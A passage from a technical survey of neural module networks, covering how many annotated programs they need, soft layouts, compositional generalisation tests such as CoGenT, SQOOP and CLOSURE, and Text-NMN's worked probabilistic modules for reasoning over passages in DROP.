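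Johnson and colleagues ran a similar test on CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions about CLEVR images written by online workers who were asked for questions a smart robot would find hard. The questions had to have answers that occur in CLEVR, and the researchers removed any that most other workers could not answer. Trained only on CLEVR, with 18,000 programs, the system scored 54.0%, against 50.4% for the attention network. Further training on 17,817 human questions and their answers raised these scores to 66.6% and 57.6%. In the system, this step changed only the generator, which learned, for example, to connect "box", a word that CLEVR does not use, with an existing module.

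Both results favour the module network. But its 66.6% is about 29 points below its score on generated questions about the same kind of images. Some questions needed an operation missing from the inventory, and others used words such as "left" in a different sense from CLEVR's.

### How many programs are enough?

CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, and Johnson and colleagues found that the generator learned to write nearly all of them after seeing at most 4%. They took this as a sign that it had learned the underlying structure of the questions.

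That structure is quite small, however. As Johnson and colleagues explain in the paper that introduced CLEVR, all the questions come from 90 families. Each family has one program template and about four sentence templates, which are filled in with colours, shapes, sizes, materials and spatial relations. "How many red things are there?" and "How many blue things are there?" have distinct programs that differ only in the colour. The 18,000 programs average about 200 per family, and even 9,000 average about 100. Most of the "unseen" programs are therefore new fillings of templates that the program generator has seen many times. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of programs may cover every structure in CLEVR. They ran the short-to-long test for this reason, and accuracy fell sharply when whole families were removed from training.

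Later systems needed far fewer programs on CLEVR, which fits this explanation. In this table, "paired" means that the system received the program together with its question.

| Paired programs | Average per family | System | CLEVR accuracy (%) | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | about 7,800 | Johnson and colleagues | 96.9 | none |
| 18,000 | 200 | Johnson and colleagues | 95.4 | none |
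| 9,000 | 100 | Johnson and colleagues | 88.6 | none |
| 1,000 | 11 | The same method, rerun by Vedantam and colleagues | 75.7 | none |
| 1,000 | 11 | Vedantam and colleagues | 97.7 | all training programs, without their questions |
| 270 | 3 | Yi and colleagues | 99.8 | hand-written executor, labelled objects in 4,000 images |
| 180 | 2 | Yi and colleagues | 89.5 | the same |
| 90 | 1 | Yi and colleagues | 74.4 | the same |

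Vedantam and colleagues make use of questions that have no program. Their system writes a program z for such a question x, and a second network tries to reconstruct the question from the program. Training maximises:

E_{z ~ q(z | x)} [ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the program generator and p(x | z) is the network that reconstructs the question. The KL term measures how far the generator's programs stray from p(z), a model of typical programs, and β sets the weight of this term. If a program leaves out the cylinder that a question mentions, the second network will have trouble reconstructing the question, so the generator gets a useful signal before any module has run. However, the method relies on more program data than the number 1,000 suggests. On CLEVR, Vedantam and colleagues trained p(z) on every program in the training set, without the matching questions.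 Someone who had to annotate programs by hand would not have such a collection.

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) worked with only 270 programs because it replaced trained modules with Python functions. A vision network turns the image into a list of objects with their shape, colour, size, material and position, and the functions run the program on that list. Because the functions are correct from the start, a correct program earns its reward as soon as the generator finds it, provided that the list is right. This removes the main difficulty of joint training, but the designer had to write every operation and train the vision network on labelled objects. Choosing the programs also required knowledge of CLEVR's grammar, because one, two or three examples were taken from each of its 90 question families. Three per family gave almost perfect accuracy, but one was far from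 enough.

Yi and colleagues also found that a system can answer correctly with a wrong program. Trained on 9,000 programs, the system of Johnson and colleagues answers 88.6% of questions correctly but recovered only about half of the correct programs. Some mismatches are harmless because two different programs can compute the same thing, but Yi and colleagues show cases where a long, wrong program reaches the right answer by chance.

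On questions written by people, extra CLEVR programs soon stop helping. On CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues' system scored 38.7% with 100 programs, 63.4% with 1,000 and 66.6% with 18,000. Yi and colleagues' system scored 67.8% with 500 and 67.0% with 18,000. Both level off at about two-thirds, which suggests that the remaining errors have little to do with the number of CLEVR programs. Human questions are not limited to CLEVR's grammar, and more samples from that grammar add no information about questions outside it. The claim that few programs suffice is therefore well supported for new questions from a known generator, but poorly supported for questions that people write freely.

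Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) used the fewest correct programs. Their paper, *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, treats programs as a language that the generator and the modules use to communicate. It borrows a theory from cognitive science that languages become more regular because each generation learns them from a limited number of examples. At intervals during training, they replace both networks with new ones. The new generator trains on programs that the old one wrote, but too briefly to pick up their oddities, so mostly the regular patterns survive. With 100 correct programs, little more than one per question family, they report CLEVR accuracy comparable to that of Johnson and colleagues with 18,000 and of Vedantam and colleagues with 1,000. However, they keep supplying the correct programs throughout training, and conclude that layouts do not become compositional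 on their own when they are learned together with modules.

Recent systems such as ViperGPT also avoid the need for annotation, because the program comes from a language model that can already write code.

### Soft layouts on a stack

Stack-NMN, the 2018 system of Hu and colleagues, removes the discrete choice of modules during training, so it doesn't need REINFORCE. At each step, a controller network reads the question and gives every module a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The system runs all the modules and averages their results using these weights. Because the answer changes smoothly with the weights, backpropagation can train the controller too.

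Averaging raises a practical problem, because modules take different numbers of inputs and a later step may need a result from several steps before. Stack-NMN therefore keeps its attention maps on a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first to come off. To answer "Is the cube the same colour as the thing left of the sphere?", the network could proceed as follows:

1. `Find`, applied to "cube", puts a map of the cube on the stack.
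2. `Find`, applied to "sphere", puts a map of the sphere on top.
3. `Transform`, applied to "left", takes off the sphere map and puts back a map of what is to the left of it.
4. `Compare`, applied to "colour", takes off both maps and produces the answer.

The stack has to be smooth as well. It consists of slots A_1 to A_L and a pointer p, a list of numbers with a value near 1 at the current top and near 0 elsewhere. Adding a map a shifts the pointer up by one place and then updates every slot:

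A_i ← A_i (1 − p_i) + a · p_i

Each module m updates its own copy of the stack to A_m. The stack for the next step is the weighted average Σ_m w_m A_m, where w_m is the module's weight. If `Find` has weight 0.9 and `Scene` 0.1 in the first step, the top slot holds 0.9 times the cube map from `Find` plus 0.1 times the general map from `Scene`. If a larger share of the cube map would have made the right answer more probable, training raises the weight of `Find`.

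On CLEVR, Stack-NMN scored 96.5% with expert layouts and 93.0% without them. That drop of 3.5 points compares with almost 15 for N2NMN. The designer still chooses the nine modules, designs each one and sets the maximum number of steps. Some modules have little to learn, since `And` takes the smaller of two values at each position and `Or` takes the larger.

Stack-NMN mixes all its modules at each step, but the result is close to a layout with one module per step. Hu and colleagues found that, after training without expert layouts, a single module received over 98% of the weight at each step on average. When they forced a strict choice at test time, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%, so the mixing contributed about three points. Human evaluators also found Stack-NMN's steps easier to follow than those of MAC, a multi-step attention network without modules. Vedantam and colleagues' objection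 to N2NMN still applies, though, because Stack-NMN's modules also receive mixtures of the question's words and could obtain information that the layout does not show.

Expert layouts made almost no difference to Stack-NMN's accuracy on photographs. It scored 65.5% on VQA without them and 66.0% with them, and on VQA v2 it scored 64.1% without them and 64.0% with them. The layouts came from a parser and most VQA questions need little multi-step reasoning, so there was probably not much to learn from them.

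By 2018, a high CLEVR score did not require layouts. MAC scored 98.9% without modules or programs, more than Stack-NMN in either condition. The case for learning a layout rests on questions that combine familiar parts in new ways, and high CLEVR scores were a misleading guide to performance on these. Bahdanau and de Vries (2019), in *CLOSURE*, found that systems with 97 to 99% on CLEVR often failed on new combinations of familiar phrases, and that a module network did badly even when given the correct programs at test time. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020) describes a model that learns its structure from answers, without program annotations. On the CLOSURE test, it scored almost 24 points higher than comparable models and also beat a module network that received the correct program for every question.

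## How much must the designer know for the network to generalise?

Even when the network learns its layouts in training, the designer still has to decide what each module takes as input, what it can compute and what it outputs. By 2018 these decisions made little difference to accuracy on CLEVR, where very different designs scored between 97% and 99%. They mattered much more when researchers tested the same networks on combinations missing from the training data.

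### Identical blocks or purpose-built modules

Johnson and colleagues gave every module the same design, a residual block, which adds the output of a few convolutional layers to their input. Any module can therefore follow any other, but nobody can tell from the grid of 25,088 numbers that a module passes to the next which objects it has selected.

Researchers can estimate afterwards which image regions a module selected by computing how strongly each region affects the answer. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, found this unreliable. In their example, one module should find a brown cylinder and a later module reports its colour. When they replaced the later module with one that reports size, the estimated focus of the earlier module moved, although its computation had not changed.

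Mascharka and colleagues kept the function list and program generator of Johnson and colleagues but redesigned the modules for their jobs. Modules that select objects pass on a single attention map, and most modules can also read the image directly. The designs contain a good deal of human knowledge:

- `Attention`, which looks for a property such as "metal", multiplies the image features by the incoming map, so it works only on what earlier modules selected.
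- `Relate` uses filters that reach across the whole image, because an object at the far left affects what counts as "right of it" at the far right.
- `Same` compares the selected object with every other position.
- `And` and `Or` have nothing to learn, as in Stack-NMN.

As in the original network, the values in a map do not have to add up to one.

With correct programs for all training questions, this network scored 98.7% on CLEVR, against 96.9% for the network of identical blocks. Mascharka and colleagues saw in the visible maps that a 14 by 14 grid could not separate objects that were close together. A finer grid and a small penalty on stray attention raised the score to 99.1%.

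### The colour-swap test

CoGenT, the companion split of CLEVR, tests whether a network can separate an object's colour from its shape. In the training images, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the second test condition, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any colour in both conditions.

| Accuracy (%) | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
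|---|---|---|
| Attention network without modules | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Identical blocks (Johnson and colleagues) | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| Purpose-built modules (Mascharka and colleagues) | 98.8 | 75.4 |

Both module networks lost about 23 points, and the careful design added less than two points on the swapped colours. A better layout would not have helped much, because the swap changes the images but not the programs. The failure occurs inside individual modules. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a network that never sees a red cube has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to colour and not shape.

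Mascharka and colleagues could trace the error because their maps are readable. Their network's accuracy on shapes fell from 90% with familiar colours to 22% with swapped ones, while its accuracy on colours fell only from 91% to 84%. In one image, the module for cubes ignored a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. Accuracy on colours probably fell less because every colour appears on spheres as well as on one other shape, which makes shape a poor guide to colour. But a module can find all the cubes in the training images by picking grey, blue, brown and yellow objects that are not spheres, and every training answer would still be right.

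The purpose-built modules adapted better when both teams trained their networks further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions with swapped colours. The identical blocks rose to 92.7% on the swapped colours but fell to 76.1% on the original ones. Johnson and colleagues expected that further training on both conditions together would have reduced this drop. The purpose-built modules reached 96.3% on the swapped colours and 96.9% on the original ones. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, later work with more program supervision, extra training data and objectives that separate attributes reduced the CoGenT failures but did not eliminate them.

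### Rivals without modules

If readable modules and hundreds of thousands of programs buy so little on new colours, a designer may ask why they should bother with modules at all. FiLM, a network from 2017, made this objection hard to dismiss. An LSTM turns the question into a list of multipliers γ and a list of offsets β, which adjust a fixed stack of convolutional blocks:

h_out = h_in + ReLU(γ ⊙ h̃ + β)

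h_in is the block's input, h̃ is the result of its convolutions, ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Every question runs through the same blocks in the same order. FiLM needs no layout, program or module inventory, and it scored 97.6% on CLEVR, more than the identical blocks with 700,000 programs. MAC scored 98.9%, close to the purpose-built modules' score.

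The generic networks did no worse on CoGenT either. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) compared them with module networks that were given the correct programs. On swapped-colour questions that ask for an object's shape, FiLM and MAC both scored about 36% and the identical blocks scored 37%.

Researchers moved to generic networks. *The Quest for Visual Understanding* (2025), a survey, links the decline of module networks to transformers such as LXMERT and ViLBERT, which came out in 2019. These train on large collections of images and text and need no handcrafted modules. Their success is good evidence that generic networks can answer ordinary questions, but it doesn't settle how a network handles familiar words in pairings it did not see in training.

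### One partner per character

Bahdanau and colleagues designed SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), their test of 36 characters and 4 spatial relations, to answer this question. Each image shows five characters at random positions, and each question has the form X R Y, such as "is there an A left of a B?" When the answer is no, the image still contains an A to the left of some other character, and some other character to the left of a B. A network therefore cannot succeed by checking only which characters are present or only half of the question.

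The difficulty depends on k, the number of right-hand partners each left-hand character has in training. With k = 1, the network might see questions about A only with G as the partner. It trains on 36 × 4 × k questions and is tested on the remaining 36 × 4 × (35 − k). The training set always has a million examples, so with k = 1 there are about 7,000 images per question. Because the questions vary so little, the network can treat "A and G" as one unit without making any errors in training.

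The module network in this test is very plain. It uses three modules of one general design, and each receives one word of the question. If h stands for the image features and 0 for an empty input, the researchers compared two main layouts:

- Tree: `f[R]( f[X](h, 0), f[Y](h, 0) )`
- Chain: `f[R]( f[Y]( f[X](h, 0), 0 ), 0 )`

In the tree, two modules can each locate one character, and the third can compare the positions without information about which characters they belong to. In the chain, the modules run one after another.

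The tree solved every version of the test, including k = 1, with almost no errors. D'Amario and colleagues later repeated the experiment and measured accuracies of 99.8% and 99.96% with two module designs. The generic networks did much worse at k = 1, where FiLM had an error rate of 34.7% and MAC 13.7%. A conventional network and a Relation Network, which compares all pairs of image positions, failed to learn the task for any k. FiLM and MAC had error rates under 1% when training covered all pairs, so they could answer the questions but had not learned to recombine the words at k = 1.

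MAC's error varied widely between runs. Three of the 15 runs had an error rate of only about 0.5%, and in these MAC had learned to use one of its steps for X and another for Y. Doubling the size of its internal vectors cut the average error to 4.6%, but results still varied a lot. A generic network can therefore learn the right solution, but whether it does depends partly on its random starting weights.

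Using modules did not guarantee generalisation. The chain used the same modules and words as the tree, but it was barely better than guessing at k = 1 and still failed badly at k = 18. Five trained copies of the chain hardly agreed on the test questions. A version of the chain that also fed the image features to every module did about as well as the generic networks.

A likely reason is that in a tree, the module for B always receives the plain image, whatever the other character is. In a chain, it receives the output of the module for A, which is unfamiliar if A and B never appeared together in training.

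### Taking the designer's knowledge away

Bahdanau and colleagues first supplied the tree and assigned the words to the modules by hand. They then let training determine each in turn.

To learn the layout, the network chose only between the tree and the chain. It ran both and averaged their answers, using a probability that training could change:

p(yes) = p(tree) · p(yes | tree) + p(chain) · p(yes | chain)

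The table shows the results for k = 1, averaged over five runs. Each word has its own convolution weights in the residual design, while in the `Find` design all words share these weights and each word has only its own set of multipliers.

| Module design | p(tree) at the start | p(tree) at the end | Test errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
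| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| `Find` | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5 |
| `Find` | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| `Find` | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

When the tree layout started with a low probability, training did not settle on it. With residual modules and even starting odds, training never settled on either layout, but the model still made few errors. When the researchers tested the two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%, so the model's accuracy came mostly from the tree. With more varied training data, at k = 18, even odds always led to the tree, but a starting probability of 0.1 did so in only three of five runs with residual modules and in none with `Find`. As Bahdanau and colleagues note, a real system has far more than two layouts to choose from, and a 10% chance of starting with the right one would be lucky.

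They next fixed the tree and let each module learn its own mixture of the three question words. At k = 1, this network's average error rate was 27.2%, about twice MAC's. At k = 2, nine of its ten runs were almost perfect, while MAC succeeded in one of ten. Training with a second partner for each character therefore largely replaced the hand-made assignment of words to modules, but only because the designer had already supplied the tree.

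Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found a similar effect of variety in networks without modules. They trained an ordinary image network to name two of an object's attributes, such as shape and colour, and showed it only some of the pairings. More images of the same pairings did not help with new ones, but more values and more pairings did. They also proved that two pairings per value are enough to generalise to new pairings if the network represents an object as the sum of one vector for each attribute. Their networks developed this representation only when the training data were very diverse. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on new pairings but were far from reliable. A designer can therefore replace some structure with more varied data.

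### What the modules pass to each other

SQOOP has one sentence pattern, so a single tree fits every question. CLEVR's programs are much more varied, and Bahdanau and de Vries used them to test whether modules still work in new arrangements. CLEVR uses matching phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube", in only some types of question. Their CLOSURE benchmark puts these phrases into seven types of question where they never occur in CLEVR. One question identifies a cube as the one with the ball's colour and asks whether anything stands behind that cube, which places a matching phrase inside a spatial one.

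They compared the identical blocks of Johnson and colleagues with a new design, the Vector-NMN. Each of its modules receives the image directly but passes on only a short vector containing each feature's highest value over all positions. In the implementation that D'Amario and colleagues describe, this vector has 128 numbers instead of the 25,088 in a full grid. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on CLEVR alone.

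| Where the matching phrase appears | MAC | Identical blocks, correct programs | Vector modules, correct programs | Vector modules, predicted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spatial phrase | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 76.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| In a comparison | 65.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| In a comparison with a spatial phrase | 66.2 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
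| After "or" | 75.2 | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 |
| After "or", with a spatial phrase | 70.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 | 47.4 |
| After "and", with a spatial phrase | 63.7 | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 |

The identical blocks averaged 73.8% over the seven tests when given a correct program for every question. MAC averaged the same without programs. The vector modules averaged 94.4%, so narrowing the connection between modules raised the score by about 20 points. Bahdanau and de Vries suspected that large grids make it too easy for modules to pass on information that is useful only in the arrangements seen in training. Further experiments suggested that the improvement came mainly from the step that reduces the grid to a vector.

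The last column shows that good modules also need correct programs. With programs from a trained generator, the average fell to 75.6%, hardly better than MAC. The system of Yi and colleagues, whose hand-written functions make no errors of their own, scored only 33.3% on the "and" questions because its generator wrote the wrong programs.

These results conflict with those on SQOOP, where identical blocks in a tree generalised almost perfectly. Bahdanau and de Vries did not settle why. One plausible explanation is that SQOOP changes only the words that go into a fixed tree, while CLOSURE also changes which modules feed into which.

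Adding 36 questions from each of the seven types to the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. The systems with programs reached their usual CLEVR level on six types, while MAC stayed 5 to 20 points short on most of them. MAC did better on "and" questions when the new examples came without programs. The REINFORCE search never tried the right programs, and the vector modules scored 40.8%. MAC, which does not need to find a program, reached 93.0%.

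### How finely to divide the work

The designer must also decide how many jobs one module should do. D'Amario and colleagues compared networks with a single module for all jobs, one for each group of related jobs (such as those concerning colour) and one for each job. They varied this separately at three stages: the encoder that first processes the image, the modules in the layout, and the classifier that gives the answer. All the networks received correct layouts.

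The main test used handwritten digits that vary in colour, size and lighting, with 450 combinations in all. All designs scored close to 100% on combinations seen in training. On new ones, designs with one module per group did best, particularly at the image encoder, which most module networks share among all jobs. The gap between designs reached about 15 points in some tasks. Training on ten times as many images did not improve results on new combinations, so the designs with many modules were not simply short of data.

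The same change helped the Vector-NMN on CoGenT. With eight image encoders for groups such as colours, shapes and counting, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.3% on swapped colours and from 40% to 52% on questions about shape. Accuracy on familiar colours fell from 98.0% to 94.4%.

Separate encoders lowered the score on all seven CLOSURE tests, for example from 91.5% to 70.3% on the first "or" test. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more modules allow more different networks, so a new program may produce a network less like any that was trained. Finer division helped when the objects were new combinations but hurt when the programs were new. D'Amario and colleagues chose the groups by hand, and a designer who follows them would also have to predict which kind of novelty the network will meet.

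### When a module learns only its own job

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically why modules fail to specialise. Its simplest example has eight objects, one for each combination of size, shape and colour. The input gives an object's three attributes and an index number unique to that object. One part of the output depends only on the attributes, and the other is unique to each object.

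A network can get the first part right by using either the attributes or the index numbers. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first generalises. If the network uses the attributes, a few examples are enough, since three randomly chosen objects contain all the necessary information with a probability of 57%, and four with 91%. If it uses the index numbers, it is memorising and has to see all eight objects.

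Jarvis and colleagues solved the training process exactly for linear networks, which only multiply their input by two matrices in turn. A network whose layers are shared by everything always learns a mixture of the two ways. For an output that copies one attribute, their equations put this final weight on the attribute itself:

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + k r²)

Here n is the number of attributes, k is the number of copies of the index in the input, and r is the strength of the index signal. The share of the answer that doesn't come from the attribute comes from the index. With three attributes and one copy of the index at strength 1, the attribute contributes 8/9 of the answer. With three attributes and k r² equal to 8, it contributes half.

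Separating the two kinds of output into different modules helped, but the network became fully systematic only when separate modules handled the attributes and the index at both input and output. If a module for attributes had to produce even some of the object-specific outputs, the benefit disappeared. Full systematicity is a strict standard, since a network with a weight of 8/9 on the right attribute would usually still answer correctly. The theory therefore explains how specialisation fails better than it predicts how often the failure leads to wrong answers.

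A test with an ordinary non-linear network agreed with the theory. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name each digit and also to give the whole number one of 1,000 labels. When the two tasks shared layers, learning to label the whole number spoiled generalisation on naming the digits. With two separate streams of half the width, the network named the digits almost perfectly in new images.

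The CoGenT failure fits this account, because the colours of cubes in training gave the network a second, misleading way to reach the right answer. In an example from Jarvis and colleagues, a module meant to detect red could likewise learn to detect Ferrari logos if red things in its training images often carried one. Giving a module the right name and place in the layout does not prevent this.

In more recent work too, generalisation depends mainly on the modules matching the task's structure, which someone knew in advance in each case. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from part of its range. A network with a separate stream for each input extended the function correctly to regions without training data, while a fully connected network did not. Each stream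 had learned the part of the function that depends on its input, up to a scale and a constant. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) adds that modular networks can need far fewer examples when their division matches the structure of the task.

Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, tried to do without this knowledge. Their network divides the image among modules that have their own weights but no assigned functions, and the modules exchange messages through a shared channel. At the three hardest settings of SQOOP, it was the most accurate of the models compared, which included FiLM and a transformer, and at the hardest it led by 5.1 points. A version that chose which messages to read differently did equally well, so Willems and colleagues credit the division into modules rather than their particular channel.

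They left out neural module networks, arguing that these generalise on SQOOP only when a person supplies both the layout and the assignment of words. That is slightly too strong. In the 2019 experiments, networks built from `Find` modules learned the tree layout from a starting probability of 50%, and seeing each character with two partners in training was usually enough to learn the assignment. The omission also means that their comparison lacks the hand-built tree, which had solved the hardest setting seven years earlier.

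## How do modules reason over text, numbers and dates?

In 2019, two research groups adapted module networks to questions about text. One group worked on DROP, whose questions require counting, comparing and arithmetic. The other worked on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Both kept attention maps, but each map gives a weight to every word of a text instead of every region of an image.

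### What changes when an image becomes a paragraph

The original module network chose its answer from a fixed list of labels, but the answer to a question about a paragraph can be any phrase in it or a number that isn't there. Dua and colleagues found that 66% of the answers in DROP are numbers. In a sample of 350 questions, almost 29% needed a subtraction, and answering a question took an average of 2.2 separate phrases, 26 words apart. Connecting these phrases is also harder than connecting regions of an image, because "left of" is the same direction in every image, while a paragraph can mention a kick, its length and the kicker in any order and in different sentences.

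One solution is to turn the paragraph into a database first, as Malinowski and Fritz did with pictures of rooms. Dua and colleagues used existing language tools to convert each passage into a table of who did what to whom. They then ran a semantic parser built for questions about Wikipedia tables, from *Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables* (Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner, 2017). The main score on DROP is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the words of the given answer overlap with those of the correct one. It is zero if the numbers differ. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) lists one of these table-based systems at 13.4 on the test questions, against 8.6 for simple heuristics. Human experts scored 96.4.

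*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Text-NMN, which keeps the passage as text and replaces the table operations with modules, most of them trained.

### Data types and modules

Before any module runs, BERT, Google's 2018 language model, reads the question and passage together and turns each word into a vector that reflects its context. A smaller version of the system replaces BERT with a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. A separate step lists all the numbers and dates in the passage.

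Every value that passes between modules is a set of probabilities:

- Question attention and paragraph attention give each word a weight, and the weights add up to one.
- A number or date is a probability for each number or date in the passage.
- A count is a probability for each whole number from 0 to 9.
- A time difference is a probability for each possible gap in years between two dates in the passage.
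- A span, the form of answers copied from the passage, gives each word one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last.

A module can therefore assign 60% probability to one number and 40% to another, and later modules calculate with both. This lets backpropagation train the modules, as the attention maps do in the image networks.

| Module | Input → output | Job |
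|---|---|---|
| `find` | question attention → paragraph attention | Marks passage words that match the attended question words |
| `filter` | question and paragraph attention → paragraph attention | Keeps part of a selection |
| `relocate` | question and paragraph attention → paragraph attention | Moves from a selected phrase to a related one |
| `find-num`, `find-date` | paragraph attention → number or date | Reads off the number or date that belongs to a phrase |
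| `find-max-num`, `find-min-num` | paragraph attention → paragraph attention | Keeps the phrase with the largest or smallest number |
| `compare-num-lt` | two paragraph attentions → paragraph attention | Keeps the phrase with the smaller number |
| `time-diff` | two paragraph attentions → time difference | Subtracts one date from another |
| `count` | paragraph attention → count | Counts the marked phrases |
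| `span` | paragraph attention → span | Turns a selection into an answer |

Similar modules compare numbers in the other direction and compare dates.

### A parser that follows the types

The parser writes the program one module at a time, and at each point it considers only modules whose output has the type needed there. Gupta and colleagues took this constraint from the table parser of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The parser never writes `relocate(count(find))`, for example, because `relocate` does not accept a count. The constraint excludes many senseless programs that the CLEVR system of Johnson and colleagues would have run, but it does not exclude all wrong ones. `span(relocate(find))` is well formed, but it would answer "Who kicked the longest field goal?" with the kicker of any field goal.

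As in N2NMN, each module receives the parser's attention over the question's words as an extra input, and the program itself contains no words from the question. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", `find` should receive "field goal", `filter` should receive "in the second quarter" and `relocate` should receive "who kicked". This lets a single `find` module handle any phrase, because the word vectors already carry much of each word's meaning.

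For each training question, the system takes the four programs that the parser rates as most probable and maximises:

J = Σ_z p(y | z) · p(z | q)

Here q is the question, z is a program and y is the correct answer. Unlike REINFORCE, this method sums over several programs and does not depend on sampled rewards. Answers alone were still too weak a training signal, so Gupta and colleagues added an extra training objective and labels generated by rules for a tenth of the questions.

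### From question to answer

Take this invented passage: "In the first quarter, Mills kicked a 51-yard field goal. In the second quarter, Ortega kicked a 28-yard field goal, and Brandt replied with a 44-yard field goal." The question is who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter, and its program is:

`span(relocate(find-max-num(filter(find))))`

The right answer is Brandt. Mills kicked the longest field goal of all, but in the wrong quarter.

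**`find`** compares every question word with every passage word. If u_i is the vector of question word i and v_j that of passage word j, it computes:

S_ij = w · [u_i ; v_j ; u_i ∘ v_j]

A_i = softmax(S_i)

P = Σ_i Q_i A_i

The semicolons join vectors end to end, ∘ multiplies them entry by entry, and w is a list of trained weights. The output P is the average of the rows A_i, weighted by the question attention Q. If the question attention is on "field goal", a good `find` would put about a third of the weight on each of the three kicks.

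**`filter`** first averages the vectors of its own question words, "in the second quarter", into one vector q. It then gives each passage word a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the incoming map by it:

M_j = σ(w_filter · [q ; v_j ; q ∘ v_j])

P_filtered = normalise(M ∘ P)

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and the last step rescales the map so that it sums to 1 again. If the scores are 0.1 for Mills's kick and 0.95 for each of the other two, the new weights are 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475.

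**`find-max-num`** starts with the calculation of `find-num`, which links each passage word i to each number j in the passage. If v_nj is the vector of that number, the steps are:

S_ij = v_i · W v_nj

A_i = softmax(S_i)

T = Σ_i P_i A_i

W is a trained matrix. When `find-num` runs on its own, it also adds the probabilities of equal numbers. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a 2 with probability 0.1 and another 2 with probability 0.4 become a single 2 with probability 0.5. In the invented passage, if each kick is linked only to its own length, T is 0.475 for 28, 0.475 for 44 and 0.05 for 51.

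Simply picking the largest number would not be differentiable. The module instead computes what the largest would be if someone drew three numbers at random from T. The largest of three draws is at most n_j only if all three are, so, with the numbers in increasing order:

T_max(n_j) = p(x ≤ n_j)³ − p(x ≤ n_{j−1})³

This gives 0.475³ ≈ 0.11 for 28, 0.95³ − 0.475³ ≈ 0.75 for 44, and 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14 for 51. The module then maps these probabilities back to the words they came from by scaling each word's share of number j by T_max(n_j) / T(n_j).

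**`relocate`** moves the weight from each kick to its kicker. It scores every pair of passage words, using a vector q that now stands for "who kicked":

R_ij = w_relocate · [(q + v_i) ; v_j ; (q + v_i) ∘ v_j]

P_relocated = Σ_i P_i softmax(R_i)

If it makes every link correctly, "Brandt" gets 0.75, "Mills" 0.14 and "Ortega" 0.11, and `span` returns "Brandt".

| Weight after each module | Mills, 51 yards | Ortega, 28 yards | Brandt, 44 yards |
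|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| `filter` | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| `find-max-num` | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| `relocate` | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The example also shows how a small error can grow. `find-max-num` almost tripled the weight that `filter` had left on Mills's 51-yard kick, because the longest kick needs to turn up in only one of the three draws. If `filter` had given that kick a score of 0.5 and the others a score of 1, the weights entering `find-max-num` would have been 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The 51-yard kick would then have received 0.49 and the 44-yard kick 0.45, so the system would have answered "Mills". Fewer draws would reduce this effect, but with a single draw the module would just return its input. The module also puts less weight on the maximum in longer lists. Among ten field goals with equal weights, the longest gets only 27%, though this is still the highest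 share.

### Comparing two uncertain numbers

Gupta and colleagues give an example question that asks whether the 25 to 44 year olds or the 45 to 64 year olds were the smaller group. The passage gives 15.3% for the first group and 10.3% for the second. The program is `span(compare-num-lt(find, find))`, and the `compare-num-lt` module has to link each age group to its percentage rather than to 25, 44, 45 or 64, which are also numbers in the passage. It did so, and the program returned "45 to 64".

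`compare-num-lt` runs `find-num` on each of its two inputs, P1 and P2, to get two sets of probabilities, N1 and N2. It then adds up the probability of every pair in which the first number is smaller:

p(N1 < N2) = Σ_i Σ_j 1[n_i < n_j] · N1(n_i) · N2(n_j)

The term 1[n_i < n_j] is one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. Suppose N1 is 10 with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, while N2 is 20 with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3. There are four pairs:

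| N1 | N2 | Probability | Is N1 smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | yes |
| 10 | 40 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | yes |
| 30 | 20 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | no |
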